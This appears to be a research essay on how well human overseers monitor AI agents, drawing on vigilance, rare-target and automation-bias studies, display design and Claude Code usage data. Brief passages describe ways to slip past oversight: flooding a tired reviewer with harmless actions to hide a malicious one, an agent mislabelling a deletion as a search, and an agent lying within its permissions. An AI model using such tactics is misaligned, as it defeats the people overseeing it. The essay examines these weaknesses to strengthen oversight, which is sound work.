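There is evidence for both overload and underload theories. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* cites findings that people decline faster when the task demands more of them, especially if they are short of sleep, as overload theories predict. It also cites a finding that people who describe themselves as mindless do worse when targets are rare, which fits underload theories. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that early underload theories had trouble explaining why people find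 such dull work stressful and tiring. In newer versions, people still have the attention but gradually divert some of it to daydreams and other concerns, and keeping it on the task takes effort.

Robison and colleagues tested these theories with feedback. All 595 students in their first experiment had a ten-second pause after each block, but only half saw their accuracy for the block. By the fitted trend, the hit rate fell by two or three points for students who saw their accuracy and by 13 for the others. In a second experiment, with 99 students and twice as many blocks, it fell by about 7 points with feedback and 23 without. Both groups had the same rest, so the difference is hard to explain by a supply of attention that only rest can restore.

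But feedback made no difference in a third experiment, with 281 students at a much more selective university. Performance declined whether or not students saw their scores. Robison and colleagues then compared students by their reasoning test scores and found that feedback had helped the lowest scorers most and the highest scorers hardly at all. They looked for this explanation only after seeing no benefit in the third experiment, and the two groups of students may have differed in other ways. Still, feedback may not keep overseers alert if a company selects them for ability.

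Training with feedback seems to raise performance without stopping it from declining during a task. Robison and colleagues describe a study by Teo and others in which soldiers practised finding improvised bombs. Those who received feedback during training did better on a later test without feedback, but they still got worse as the test went on. An experiment on simple reactions had the same result. A trained overseer may therefore catch more faults than an untrained one throughout a shift, but still catch fewer at the end than at the beginning.

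Some of the benefit doesn't depend on the feedback being true. Several older studies found that people also did better with false feedback. In one, the performance of people who judged themselves declined less, much like that of people who received objective scores. Overseers may wait a long time for true feedback, so they could stop every ten minutes to rate their own attention, though nobody knows whether this would still help after months.

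### Faults that hardly ever come up

People are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even early in a watch. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated X-rays of baggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the participants missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

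Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans and colleagues slipped cancer cases into radiologists' normal work and later showed them the same cases in a set where cancer was common. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent in the other set, according to *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade report on the study. Misses can be far more frequent when a particular target is even rarer. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

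When targets are rare, people can mostly still tell a target from a harmless object, but they demand more evidence before they say "target". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had a large effect on how much evidence people required (their criterion), but no reliable effect on how well they distinguished targets from harmless objects (their sensitivity, d′). The size of the criterion shift did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true effect may be smaller than the average.

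The shift is partly sensible because it reduces false alarms. Suppose again that 10 of the 949 sessions in the enzyme search contain a serious fault, and that an overseer misses 7 per cent of faults and flags 7 per cent of sound sessions, which gives a d′ of about 2.95. If the overseer becomes more reluctant to flag sessions and misses 30 per cent of faults, but d′ stays the same, the false alarm rate falls to about 0.8 per cent.

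| | Eager overseer | Cautious overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught, out of 10 | 9.3 | 7 |
| False alarms | 66 | 7 |
| Time to check all flags, at ten minutes each | 12.5 hours | 2.3 hours |

The eager overseer spends ten more hours to catch about two more faults. The extra time would be worthwhile if the faults were leaked passwords, but not if they were spelling mistakes. However, people gradually become more cautious about flagging faults without anyone having decided that the extra misses are acceptable.

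Mind wandering may also explain a large part of the effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10 per cent of the displays for some people and in 50 per cent for others. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses. However, mind wandering was self-reported, and participants who suspected they had just made a mistake may have been readier to say that their mind had wandered. To reduce this risk, Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback.

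### Practising with more frequent targets

Telling people to try harder is unlikely to solve the problem. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* explains that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over this behaviour, even when they know the rare target matters. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that raised detection was short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. The bursts also produced more false alarms.

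In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) repeated this with letters. Their 102 students searched 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. In one version, the experimenters added a burst of 50 displays in the middle, half of them with a T. In another, they scattered 50 displays, all with a T, among the ordinary ones. After each added display, the students saw whether they had been right. Both versions raised detection in the ordinary displays by a similar amount, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. Students also searched for about a quarter of a second longer before deciding that there was no T.

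Airport security inserts images of fictitious weapons into scans of real bags and tells screeners straight away that the weapons weren't real. An organisation could likewise plant faults in an overseer's ordinary queue to learn how often that person misses one.

But such additions mainly help people find things that resemble them. When Becker and colleagues had people look for both a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. Eye tracking suggested that the features of the letter people had seen most often drew their gaze more. Planted faults would therefore do little to help an overseer notice other kinds of fault. Planted targets may also be a poor substitute for a second screener. In a simulated breast-screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve detection over having two people screen each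 case.

Feedback can make the bias worse if targets stay rare. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards caution in studies that told people after every answer whether they were right. An overseer who gets such feedback hears hundreds of times that a session was fine, and comes to expect that every session will be. Feedback on planted faults has the opposite effect because it makes faults seem more common. Caruso and colleagues found no such harm from summaries after each block of work, like those Robison and colleagues used, but only one publication had data on them.

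### When the machine has already checked

Overseers often work with a program that flags suspicious actions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews how people treat such aids. *Complacency* means checking an automated system too little, and it appears when other tasks compete for people's attention. *Automation bias* means relying on an imperfect aid instead of one's own judgement. People then miss problems that the aid did not flag, or follow its advice when it is wrong.

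Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects both groups, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. These findings are discouraging for anyone who hopes to train better overseers, because watching several agents with the help of an automated monitor meets the conditions for both complacency and automation bias.

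Experience can still reduce the damage. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
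|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted the wrong advice more than twice as often as beginners, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. The experiment was designed to win their trust and then give wrong advice far more often than a good product would, so the figures do not measure how often radiologists make such errors at work.

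Good performance can hide how much experts rely on an aid. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, professional screeners detected more than novices, and an automated aid did not change their detection rate. But they followed its advice more than the novices did. Their ratings of how much they trusted the aid were unrelated to how much they relied on it, so asking overseers whether they trust their monitor too much would probably reveal little.

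A good monitor may also make the remaining faults harder for people to find. Suppose 10 sessions in 1,000 contain a fault and the monitor catches nine. An overseer who checks the other 991 has one fault to find, a rate of about 0.1 per cent. Players of the baggage game mostly missed items that were this rare, although in the game that rate was for each kind of item, and other kinds kept appearing.

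### Attention as a limited supply

Several works from 2026 treat an overseer's attention as a supply that an organisation can spend well or badly. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the basic condition. If V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the time a proper review takes and C the reviewers' available time, then people can review everything properly only if

V × L ≤ C.

Suppose agents produce 100 outputs a day, and an overseer has six hours a day to review them. At ten minutes per review, the overseer can cover 36 per cent of the outputs. If training halves the time per review, coverage rises to 72 per cent, but it falls back to 36 per cent if the agents then produce 200 outputs a day. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that training, tools and hiring all raise capacity, but more slowly than AI output can grow.

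The choice of agent also affects how much work people have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two agents whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one agent's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. Switching to the second agent would cut reviews by about a quarter without training anyone.

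The condition treats every hour of attention as equally good. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, instead modelled a reviewer who gets tired. A program called a guard scores each action that a coding agent proposes, and either allows it or passes it to a person. The person's reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is now the number of reviews they can do before fatigue sets in. With C = 25, the person catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them by the 50th and only a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan ran the model on 125 actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge.

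| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest share of actions to pass on | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything is less safe in this model because harmless actions use up the attention needed for dangerous ones. The table also suggests that if practice doubled the number of reviews a person could do before tiring, from 25 to 50, the share of dangerous actions that got through at the best setting would fall from 42 to 22 per cent.

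An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the guard sends 88 per cent of harmless actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions lead to 44 reviews, and a reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews then approves the malicious action about 40 per cent of the time. If the guard sends only 26 per cent, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer begins to tire.

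All of this follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed, as the paper says. The simulated reviewer is perfect when fresh, never recovers and ends up missing four dangerous actions in five. Mackworth's watchers levelled off at 72 per cent detection, which suggests the assumed decline may be too steep. But they had to act only when something happened, while a reviewer who clicks "approve" hundreds of times may develop a habit that is harder to break.

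*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes oversight saturation, but it too offers analysis rather than measurements of people. Turan proposes a study that would fit the curve to real reviewers, and knows of no earlier study that has done so for agents' actions. Surveying overseers about how tired they feel could not replace such a study, because in the three experiments by Robison and colleagues, people's ratings of their own motivation accounted for only 6 to 18 per cent of the differences in how well they told targets from other characters. Planting faults at different points in a shift would measure the decline directly.

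## Does a better display do more than a better-trained person?

Even well-trained overseers get tired, trust their monitors too much and miss rare faults. A company can also change the signal instead of the overseers. This worked for the vibrating speech device. Wearers recognised more sounds as soon as the encoder dropped the weaker bands, but did no better when they repeated the test. Designers of control rooms have worked on this problem for decades, because a power plant operator, like an overseer, can't see the process itself and depends on the screen.

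### Tying a shoe by instrument

Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, ask readers to imagine tying their shoes with two robotic arms that obey typed commands. They can't see the shoe, only 15 gauges that give the three coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. The gauges show where everything is, but it would be very hard to use them to tie a bow or notice that a lace had snapped. Traditional control rooms worked much like this, with one indicator for each sensor.

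Vicente and Rasmussen call such meters *rote instruments*, a term they take from the psychologist Runeson. A ruler, for example, measures length, and someone who knows the formulas can use it to work out areas and volumes. A *smart instrument* measures what the person wants to know. A polar planimeter gives the area of any flat shape directly but is useless for other jobs. An agent's log is closer to the ruler, since each line records one action and the overseer has to work out whether the actions together indicate a problem.

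*Ecological interface design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) turned the idea into a design method. It distinguishes skill (practised responses that need no thought), rules (a familiar sign that calls for a familiar action) and knowledge (reasoning about goals and causes). A display should support all three without making people think harder than the task requires. A red square that means "open this session" supports a rule. When an agent does something that no rule covers, the overseer needs to reason about what it is trying to achieve and how. To support this reasoning, Vicente and Rasmussen's earlier paper arranges information in levels, where the level above any item explains why it is there and the level below explains how it works.

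Air traffic control has a good example of a display that merges several variables into one shape. A radar screen shows where each aircraft is and how it is moving, and the controller works out which ones will come too close. Borst, Visser and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, describe a diagram that does this geometry. Aircraft A is heading for trouble if its velocity relative to aircraft B,

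v_A − v_B,

points into the protected zone around B. The diagram shows every speed and heading that A could take, and shades the triangle of those that would lead to a conflict. If the tip of A's speed arrow lies inside the triangle, the controller turns the aircraft until the tip is outside.

### Six months with a simulated plant

*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a six-month comparison on a simulated industrial plant. One group used an ecological display and the other a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. Both groups started the plant up, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with routine and unfamiliar faults. Individuals differed a lot, but overall the group with the ecological display detected and corrected faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately. Months of practice with the conventional diagram apparently did not make up for the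 lack of a better display.

A good display does not guarantee that people understand the system behind it. Borst and colleagues write that students in the long studies of this plant received no initial training, and that some did not think about what the display showed and gained only shallow knowledge. In their own experiment, 16 students learned five standard ways of resolving conflicts between aircraft. Half of them also used the diagram with the shaded triangles during training. When Borst and colleagues took the diagram away, the two groups resolved conflicts about equally well, but the students who had trained with it reasoned more laboriously and thought more about goals beyond avoiding the conflict.

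With eight people per group and two days of training, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. But a company should not assume that overseers who do well with a good display will still do well when the display fails and they have only the logs.

### Six patients at a glance

Hospitals have tested merged displays on a task much like watching several agents. In *Avatar-based versus conventional vital sign display in a central monitor*, Garot, Rössler and colleagues (2020) showed 38 anaesthetists and anaesthetic nurses a screen with six patients, two of them in danger. The conventional version showed 11 vital signs per patient as numbers and waves. The other added an animated figure of each patient, whose skin turned purple when oxygen was low and whose lungs moved at the patient's breathing rate. Participants prepared by watching a six-minute video. After viewing the screen,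 they rated each vital sign of the two endangered patients as too high, normal, too low or not perceived.

| Time to look | Vital signs recalled, out of 22: conventional | With animated figures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 7 | 11 |
| 30 seconds | 15 | 16 |

The difference at 30 seconds was small enough to be chance. At 10 seconds, the typical workload score was also lower with the figures, 67 compared with 77. So the merged display helped most when people had little time, as they would in fast oversight.

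Thirteen of the 22 signs were normal, however, so answering "normal" every time would have scored 13. The scores therefore depend partly on how willing people were to answer when unsure. Garot and colleagues also developed the display they were testing. A later study by the same research programme, *User Perceptions of Different Vital Signs Monitor Modalities During High-Fidelity Simulation*, used a more realistic task in which 52 teams handled simulated emergencies. The teams performed no worse when the figure appeared beside the usual monitor, and were more likely to name the right cause when the figure served as their monitor.

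The figures also work in peripheral vision. *Human-centered visualization technologies for patient monitoring are the future* describes a test in which 38 anaesthetists could use only their peripheral vision. With the figures, the typical number of changes they identified rose from 3 to 12 in one scenario and from 3 to 8 in another. An overseer reading one agent's plan could use a similar display to monitor the other agents.

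### An hour with the flight instruments

Practice in recognising patterns can also bring large gains quickly. *Perceptual Learning Modules in Flight Training* (Kellman and Kaiser, 1994) tested this with ten students who had never flown and four pilots with 500 to 2,500 hours of experience. Everyone saw pictures of six flight instruments and pressed one of seven keys to say what the aircraft was doing, such as climbing or turning, or that the instruments contradicted each other. After a five-minute explanation, they judged 216 pictures in about an hour, learning their score and average response time after every 24 pictures.

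The students cut their response time by 55 per cent and the pilots by 58 per cent. By the end, the students were faster than the pilots had been at the start, and no less accurate. But the pilots were also new to the task, which used arrows on a still picture to represent moving needles, so this does not mean that an hour of practice replaces 500 hours of flying. The pilots were about twice as fast as the students both before and after practice.

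In a second task, people watched 20 seconds of film from an aircraft and picked its position on a map from three choices. Across 180 problems in two 90-minute sessions, they cut their response time by about 60 per cent and made fewer mistakes. A comparison group of four people who took only the first and last tests did not improve in accuracy. Nobody checked whether either skill carried over to real flying.

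Overseers could train in the same way on short clips from recorded runs. Kellman and Kaiser included examples of instruments contradicting each other because pilots meet too few real failures to learn to recognise them quickly. Overseers have the same problem with serious faults.

Aviation has also changed the display. Garot and colleagues describe synthetic vision, which draws the view a pilot would have through the window in clear weather. To find out whether the new display or the hour of practice has the larger effect, researchers would need four groups, one for each combination of old or new display with or without practice. None of these studies included all four.

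### Listening to hearts and networks

People can hear a signal while looking elsewhere. *Sonification* turns data into sounds other than speech. Tiesmeier, Tielking and colleagues (2026), in *Electrocardiogram sonification accelerates detection of ST elevation myocardial infarction*, used it to help medical students notice a common kind of heart attack, in which part of the electrical trace of each heartbeat rises above its normal level. Their encoder measures that part in 12 views of the heart and sorts each measurement into one of five levels. It then plays the 12 results as two quick runs of six tones, once every eight heartbeats. Normal results produce short, soft tones at the same pitch as the heartbeat signal, while abnormal results produce louder, longer tones at a higher or lower pitch.

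At 80 beats a minute, the tones carry at most 12 log₂ 5 ≈ 28 bits every six seconds, or fewer than 5 bits per second. The encoder discards nearly everything else in the trace.

Thirty-two students worked in pairs on a mannequin that developed a heart attack during the exercise. The pairs who also had the sound reached the diagnosis 163 seconds sooner. That is 56 per cent of the other group's average delay, which implies they took about two minutes instead of nearly five. All the students had prepared with a six-minute video and a listening exercise, in which a group of 44 that included them told healthy hearts from abnormal ones without a mistake in 660 answers. But only 15 pairs completed the comparison, and the sound was designed for the one condition they had to find.

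In *Hearing Attacks in Network Data*, Axon, Happa and colleagues (2019) tested a broader task, hearing attacks on a computer network. Each sampled packet of data became a note or chord. Busier traffic played faster, larger packets lasted longer, and incoming and outgoing packets came from the left and right. Common addresses sounded in harmony and unusual ones out of tune. Participants could hear attacks as departures from the normal sound before being told what the attacks were or how the sounds worked. They improved with training, and musical experience made no significant difference. The attacks were artificial, though, and the paper leaves open whether people could listen while doing other work or would tire of the sound.

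Debashi and Vickers (2018), in *Sonification of network traffic flow for monitoring and situational awareness*, turned network traffic into forest sounds, in which birdsong could mean that all was well and thunder that something was wrong. Users reported a lower workload than with visual tools. But Debashi and Vickers cite an experiment by Mancuso and others in which sound did not improve performance. According to Axon and colleagues, people in that experiment were searching for particular packets, which is a different task from noticing that something has changed.

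### Displays proposed for AI agents

People who run several agents often have one text window for each. A director at RISE, a Swedish research institute, had seven open when interviewed. In RISE's *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, the AI researcher Laurynas Adomaitis says of this arrangement, "It visualizes nothing." Adomaitis has explored views like those in strategy games, where a person can group, stop and start agents on a map.

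The safety researchers who argued for fast visual oversight proposed several displays. Practice would help most with the ones with a consistent mapping, where a signal always requires the same response.

| Display | What the encoder keeps | What it discards | What a viewer must learn | If the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji log | a symbol for each activity | the details, and whatever the agent doesn't report | the symbols and their usual order | symbols can stay, but a new model may use them differently |
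| Tokens coloured by a probe | the text and one or two scores per token | the rest of the activations | which colours matter in which context | engineers must train and calibrate a new probe |
| Activations as images | ideas that the encoder can turn into pictures | much that is hard to draw, such as "not" or "later" | conventions for abstract ideas | engineers must build a new translation |
| Activations as video | changes over time | depends on the encoder | what ordinary runs look like | learned patterns may become useless |
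| Swarm of agents | each agent's state and contacts | what the agents write and do in detail | normal colours and movements | colours can stay, but normal movements may change |

In an emoji log, the agent marks each step with a symbol, such as a magnifying glass for searching or a warning sign for uncertainty. An overseer could quickly spot an agent that keeps searching and backtracking. But the agent chooses the symbols, so it could hide a deletion by marking it as a search. A separate program that assigns the symbols based on the commands the agent runs would be safer.

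A probe typically computes a score such as

score = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations for one token, and w and b are numbers fixed during the probe's training. For the model Llama-3.3-70B, whose tokens researchers have already coloured with a deception probe, h contains 8,192 numbers at each layer. The probe reduces them to one, and a display could use hue and saturation to show two probes at once. If only the score mattered, a program could sound an alarm at a set level and nobody would need to watch. A person adds something by reading the coloured words in context, for instance by recognising that an apparent lie is a character's line in a story.

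Turning activations into images sounds easiest to learn because the viewer would see a dog when the model represents a dog, but a picture of a password doesn't show whether the agent means to protect or steal it. An image generator also has to fill in details, such as the dog's breed and the grass it stands on, and the viewer can't tell which details came from the model.

A video with one frame per token would also go by very fast. Coding agents write about 40 tokens per second, which would leave 25 milliseconds per frame. Schneider and Shiffrin's participants needed about 80 milliseconds per picture, even though they were looking for familiar digits. The encoder would therefore have to combine several tokens into each frame. One suggestion in the proposal is to merge hundreds of agents into a single video, which could make it hard to tell which agent caused an odd pattern.

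A swarm display shows each agent as a coloured dot and draws lines between agents that interact. It could reveal a pattern that no single log shows, such as fifty agents suddenly contacting the same one. The viewer would still have to open the logs to find out why.

### A thousand agents in four colours

Suppose a swarm display shows 1,000 agents, each in one of four colours. A choice among four carries two bits, so one frame carries at most

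1,000 × log₂ 4 = 2,000 bits.

At one frame per second, the display can carry up to 2,000 bits per second, 200 times the ten that people typically use. But it reaches this maximum only if all four colours are equally common and each agent's colour is independent of the others. If 97 per cent of agents are green and each of the other colours makes up 1 per cent, a frame carries only about 242 bits, because most dots are predictably green.

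A viewer looking for one odd agent needs far fewer bits still. If exactly one agent is red, picking it out takes log₂ 1,000, or about ten bits. If an odd agent appears in only one frame in 100, the right answer is usually "none", and a perfect viewer's answers average

0.08 + 0.01 × 10 ≈ 0.18 bits per frame,

where the first term is for whether there is an odd agent and the second for which one it is.

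| What one second contains | Bits |
|---|---|
| Everything 1,000 agents write, at 40 tokens per second each | about 150,000 |
| Four colours, all equally likely | 2,000 |
| Four colours, mostly green | about 242 |
| Which agent is odd, if exactly one is | about 10 |
| Whether an agent is odd and which, if this happens in 1 frame in 100 | about 0.18 |

(The first row assumes that the text is as predictable as English, at one bit per letter.)

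The eye can easily do the last steps when a single red dot stands out among green ones, but the encoder has to do the hard step of reducing 150,000 bits to a colour. If it wrongly turns 1 per cent of healthy agents red, the viewer sees about ten red dots in every frame and can't learn, even with practice, to tell from the display which agent actually has a problem.

### Plain words or raw signals?

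Zheng and Meister argue for describing scenes aloud to blind people instead of sending them raw images, and their argument applies to overseers as well. Because people use so little of the raw data, a machine would do nearly all of the reduction and give the person only the result, in words. Computers can already do this kind of reduction. Zheng and Meister give the example of AlexNet, a program that takes in a picture of 1.2 million bits and picks one of 1,000 kinds of object, which is ten bits. A message such as "Agent 412 copied the customer passwords to an outside server" takes two and a half seconds to read, and nobody needs training to understand it.

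With a summary, the overseer has to trust whatever wrote it instead of trusting the agent. A program may produce a clear and reassuring summary that leaves out the copied passwords, either because it failed to detect them or because it relied on a misleading account from the agent. If it runs on the same model as the agent, it may also miss the same things the agent misses.

Overseers can check some summaries against the full logs, but rare omissions are hard to catch this way. If 5 per cent of summaries leave out something serious, a random sample of 20 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one such summary (1 − 0.95²⁰). If only 1 per cent do, the chance falls to 18 per cent, and raising it to 95 per cent takes about 300 checks. Each check also requires reading the full log, which takes the time the summary was meant to save.

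Raw displays may also reveal faults that nobody thought to name. A summary will include "copied passwords" only if its writer recognises that as important, whereas Axon's listeners noticed attacks they had never heard of. Rote instruments have the same advantage over smart ones, since people can use a ruler to answer questions its maker never considered.

But even a raw display leaves things out. Axon and colleagues' encoder did not play traffic that stayed inside the network, so an attack that spread only between internal machines would have been silent. It also used the first part of the data to learn which addresses were common, so an attack already under way could have sounded normal. Overseers have to trust the encoder too. But a fixed rule for turning packets into notes is easier to check than a model that writes summaries, and no message in the data can change the rule.

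The two approaches can work together, with plain words for faults that a program recognises and a sound or peripheral display for anything unusual. Another option is an ecological display, which Borst and colleagues explain shows the range of possible actions and their limits rather than a single recommended solution, since that solution may fail in a situation its designers did not expect. For an AI agent, the display could show which files, accounts and machines the agent may change, and mark each action as inside or outside those limits. An overseer could then notice a new kind of fault whenever it crossed a boundary, and the boundaries could stay the same when the model changed. But an agent that lied to its users without exceeding its permissions would still look normal.

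## What do people who supervise AI learn with practice?

Software developers already spend many hours a week supervising AI agents, usually through ordinary text on a screen. Their tools record what they do, so researchers can see how their habits change over hundreds of sessions.

### More freedom and more interruptions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can approve each action or turn on automatic approval, and they can interrupt the agent while it works.

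Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops, and typically lasts about 45 seconds.

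Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving every step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. They may do this because they have learned when to look, which would be a skill like a radiologist's knowledge of which parts of an image to skip.

But the change of approval mode could itself raise the number of interruptions. A person who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it starts, and so has less need to interrupt. Suppose experience changed only how often people used automatic approval, and not how they behaved with or without it. The interruption rates a (with automatic approval) and m (without it) would then have to satisfy

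0.2a + 0.8m = 5 and 0.4a + 0.6m = 9,

which gives a = 21 and m = 1. It seems unlikely that people interrupt 21 times as often with automatic approval as without it, so something else probably changes too. (The calculation assumes that both kinds of session have the same number of turns.)

Experienced users may behave differently for reasons other than skill. Anthropic points out that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that some may also turn on automatic approval simply because they are tired of clicking "approve".

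Many interruptions had nothing to do with faults. Claude sorted 500,000 sampled interruptions by cause. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had enough help to carry on alone. If the 32 per cent share is the same at every level of experience, users gave context or corrections in 1.6 per cent of turns as beginners and in 2.9 per cent later. Nobody knows how many of those corrections were right, or how many faults users missed in the other turns.

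The most experienced users were also unusual. Anthropic's figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and were published five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who were bad at supervising the agent, or disliked it, may have stopped using it long before that point. Comparing the same people's early and late sessions would separate the effect of practice from the effect of some users quitting.

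Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats both this fall and the rise among its customers as good signs. Both interpretations may be right, but the intervention rate is a poor measure of how well people oversee AI if a rise and a fall can each count as improvement.

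### Knowing the work

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people. Claude read each transcript and rated, on a five-point scale from novice to expert, how much the user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who had never programmed in Python but knew exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce would count as an expert.

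Anthropic calls a session a verified success if Claude judged that the person had achieved their goal and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

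Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels, and deep expertise added little. Working in software mattered even less. People who did reached verified success in 30 per cent of sessions, compared with 26 per cent for everyone else.

Part of the link between expertise and success may come from how Anthropic measured them. Claude rated users' expertise partly by what they asked it to verify and who corrected whom. A user who asks for tests therefore looks more expert, and if the tests pass, they also count as evidence of success. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, but this doesn't remove the overlap.

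Expert users also had more to oversee. A typical prompt from a novice produced about 600 words of output, and one from an expert about 3,200. At 240 words a minute, reading everything would take the novice two and a half minutes and the expert more than 13. Much of this gap comes from experts doing different work. Among comparable sessions, each step up the scale added 13 per cent to the output, or about 63 per cent from bottom to top. Experts may well cope as the enzyme scientists did, by leaving most of the output unread. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

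These results are about knowledge of the task, which a person can have without ever watching an agent. They fit the earlier suggestion that an overseer's most durable skill is knowing what the work should look like, whichever model does it.

### Plans, tests and a quick look

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that developers rarely watch their agents at work. The researchers interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. Sixteen used agents at least several times a week.

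Most of the oversight took place before and after the agent's run. Beforehand, developers listed things the agent must not touch, agreed a plan with it and cut the job into small pieces. Small pieces finish quickly, which may be why so few people felt a need to watch. Afterwards they reviewed the result, but they often checked something easier than the code:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
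- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's summary of its changes, or asked for a diagram.
- They trusted the agent when it used a language or library they didn't know.

Each habit saves a lot of reading but can fail. An agent can depart from its plan, or write tests that miss its own mistake. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Suppose each agent is wrong on 10 per cent of tasks. Both will be wrong on only 1 per cent of tasks if their mistakes are independent, but on about 5 per cent if half of each agent's mistakes come from a shared cause.

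The developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One who worked on part of a larger system said, "I read every single line." Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

Some supervisors had learned how their agents tend to go wrong. One had noticed that after half an hour to an hour, an agent starts doing things nobody asked for. Another had found that an agent rarely recovers once it goes wrong, so it is better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. People gain this useful knowledge only by working with agents, but it may not hold for the next model.

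Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They argue that agents will always be too fast and complex for people to follow completely, so people have to settle for oversight that is good enough. They invite debate about which shortcuts are safe. Their explanation of why people skim seems fair, but the interviews did not measure what the developers missed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who ran tests felt confident even though the tests could not have revealed the hidden faults.

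### Does the job wear down the overseer?

Samir Passi, one of the three researchers behind the interviews, is more pessimistic in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which he wrote with Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and cite the developers' shortcuts as part of the evidence.

Their argument builds on the irony of automation, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is when the machine fails. An AI agent could take over the searching, comparing and questioning that used to keep a person's judgement sharp. The person would then get worse at these things, or never learn them, and would approve plans more readily. If the developer then trained the agent on those approvals, it would learn to produce confident plans that are easy to skim,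 giving people even less reason to think.

The evidence that overseers lose skill is mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research about automation and AI assistance in other kinds of work, and on people's own accounts of struggling to stay engaged. They also cite a brain-wave study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity. This may only mean they were working less hard at the time, and does not show that they had become worse at writing without help. A direct test would give overseers equally difficult sets of planted faults to find before and after a year of working with agents.

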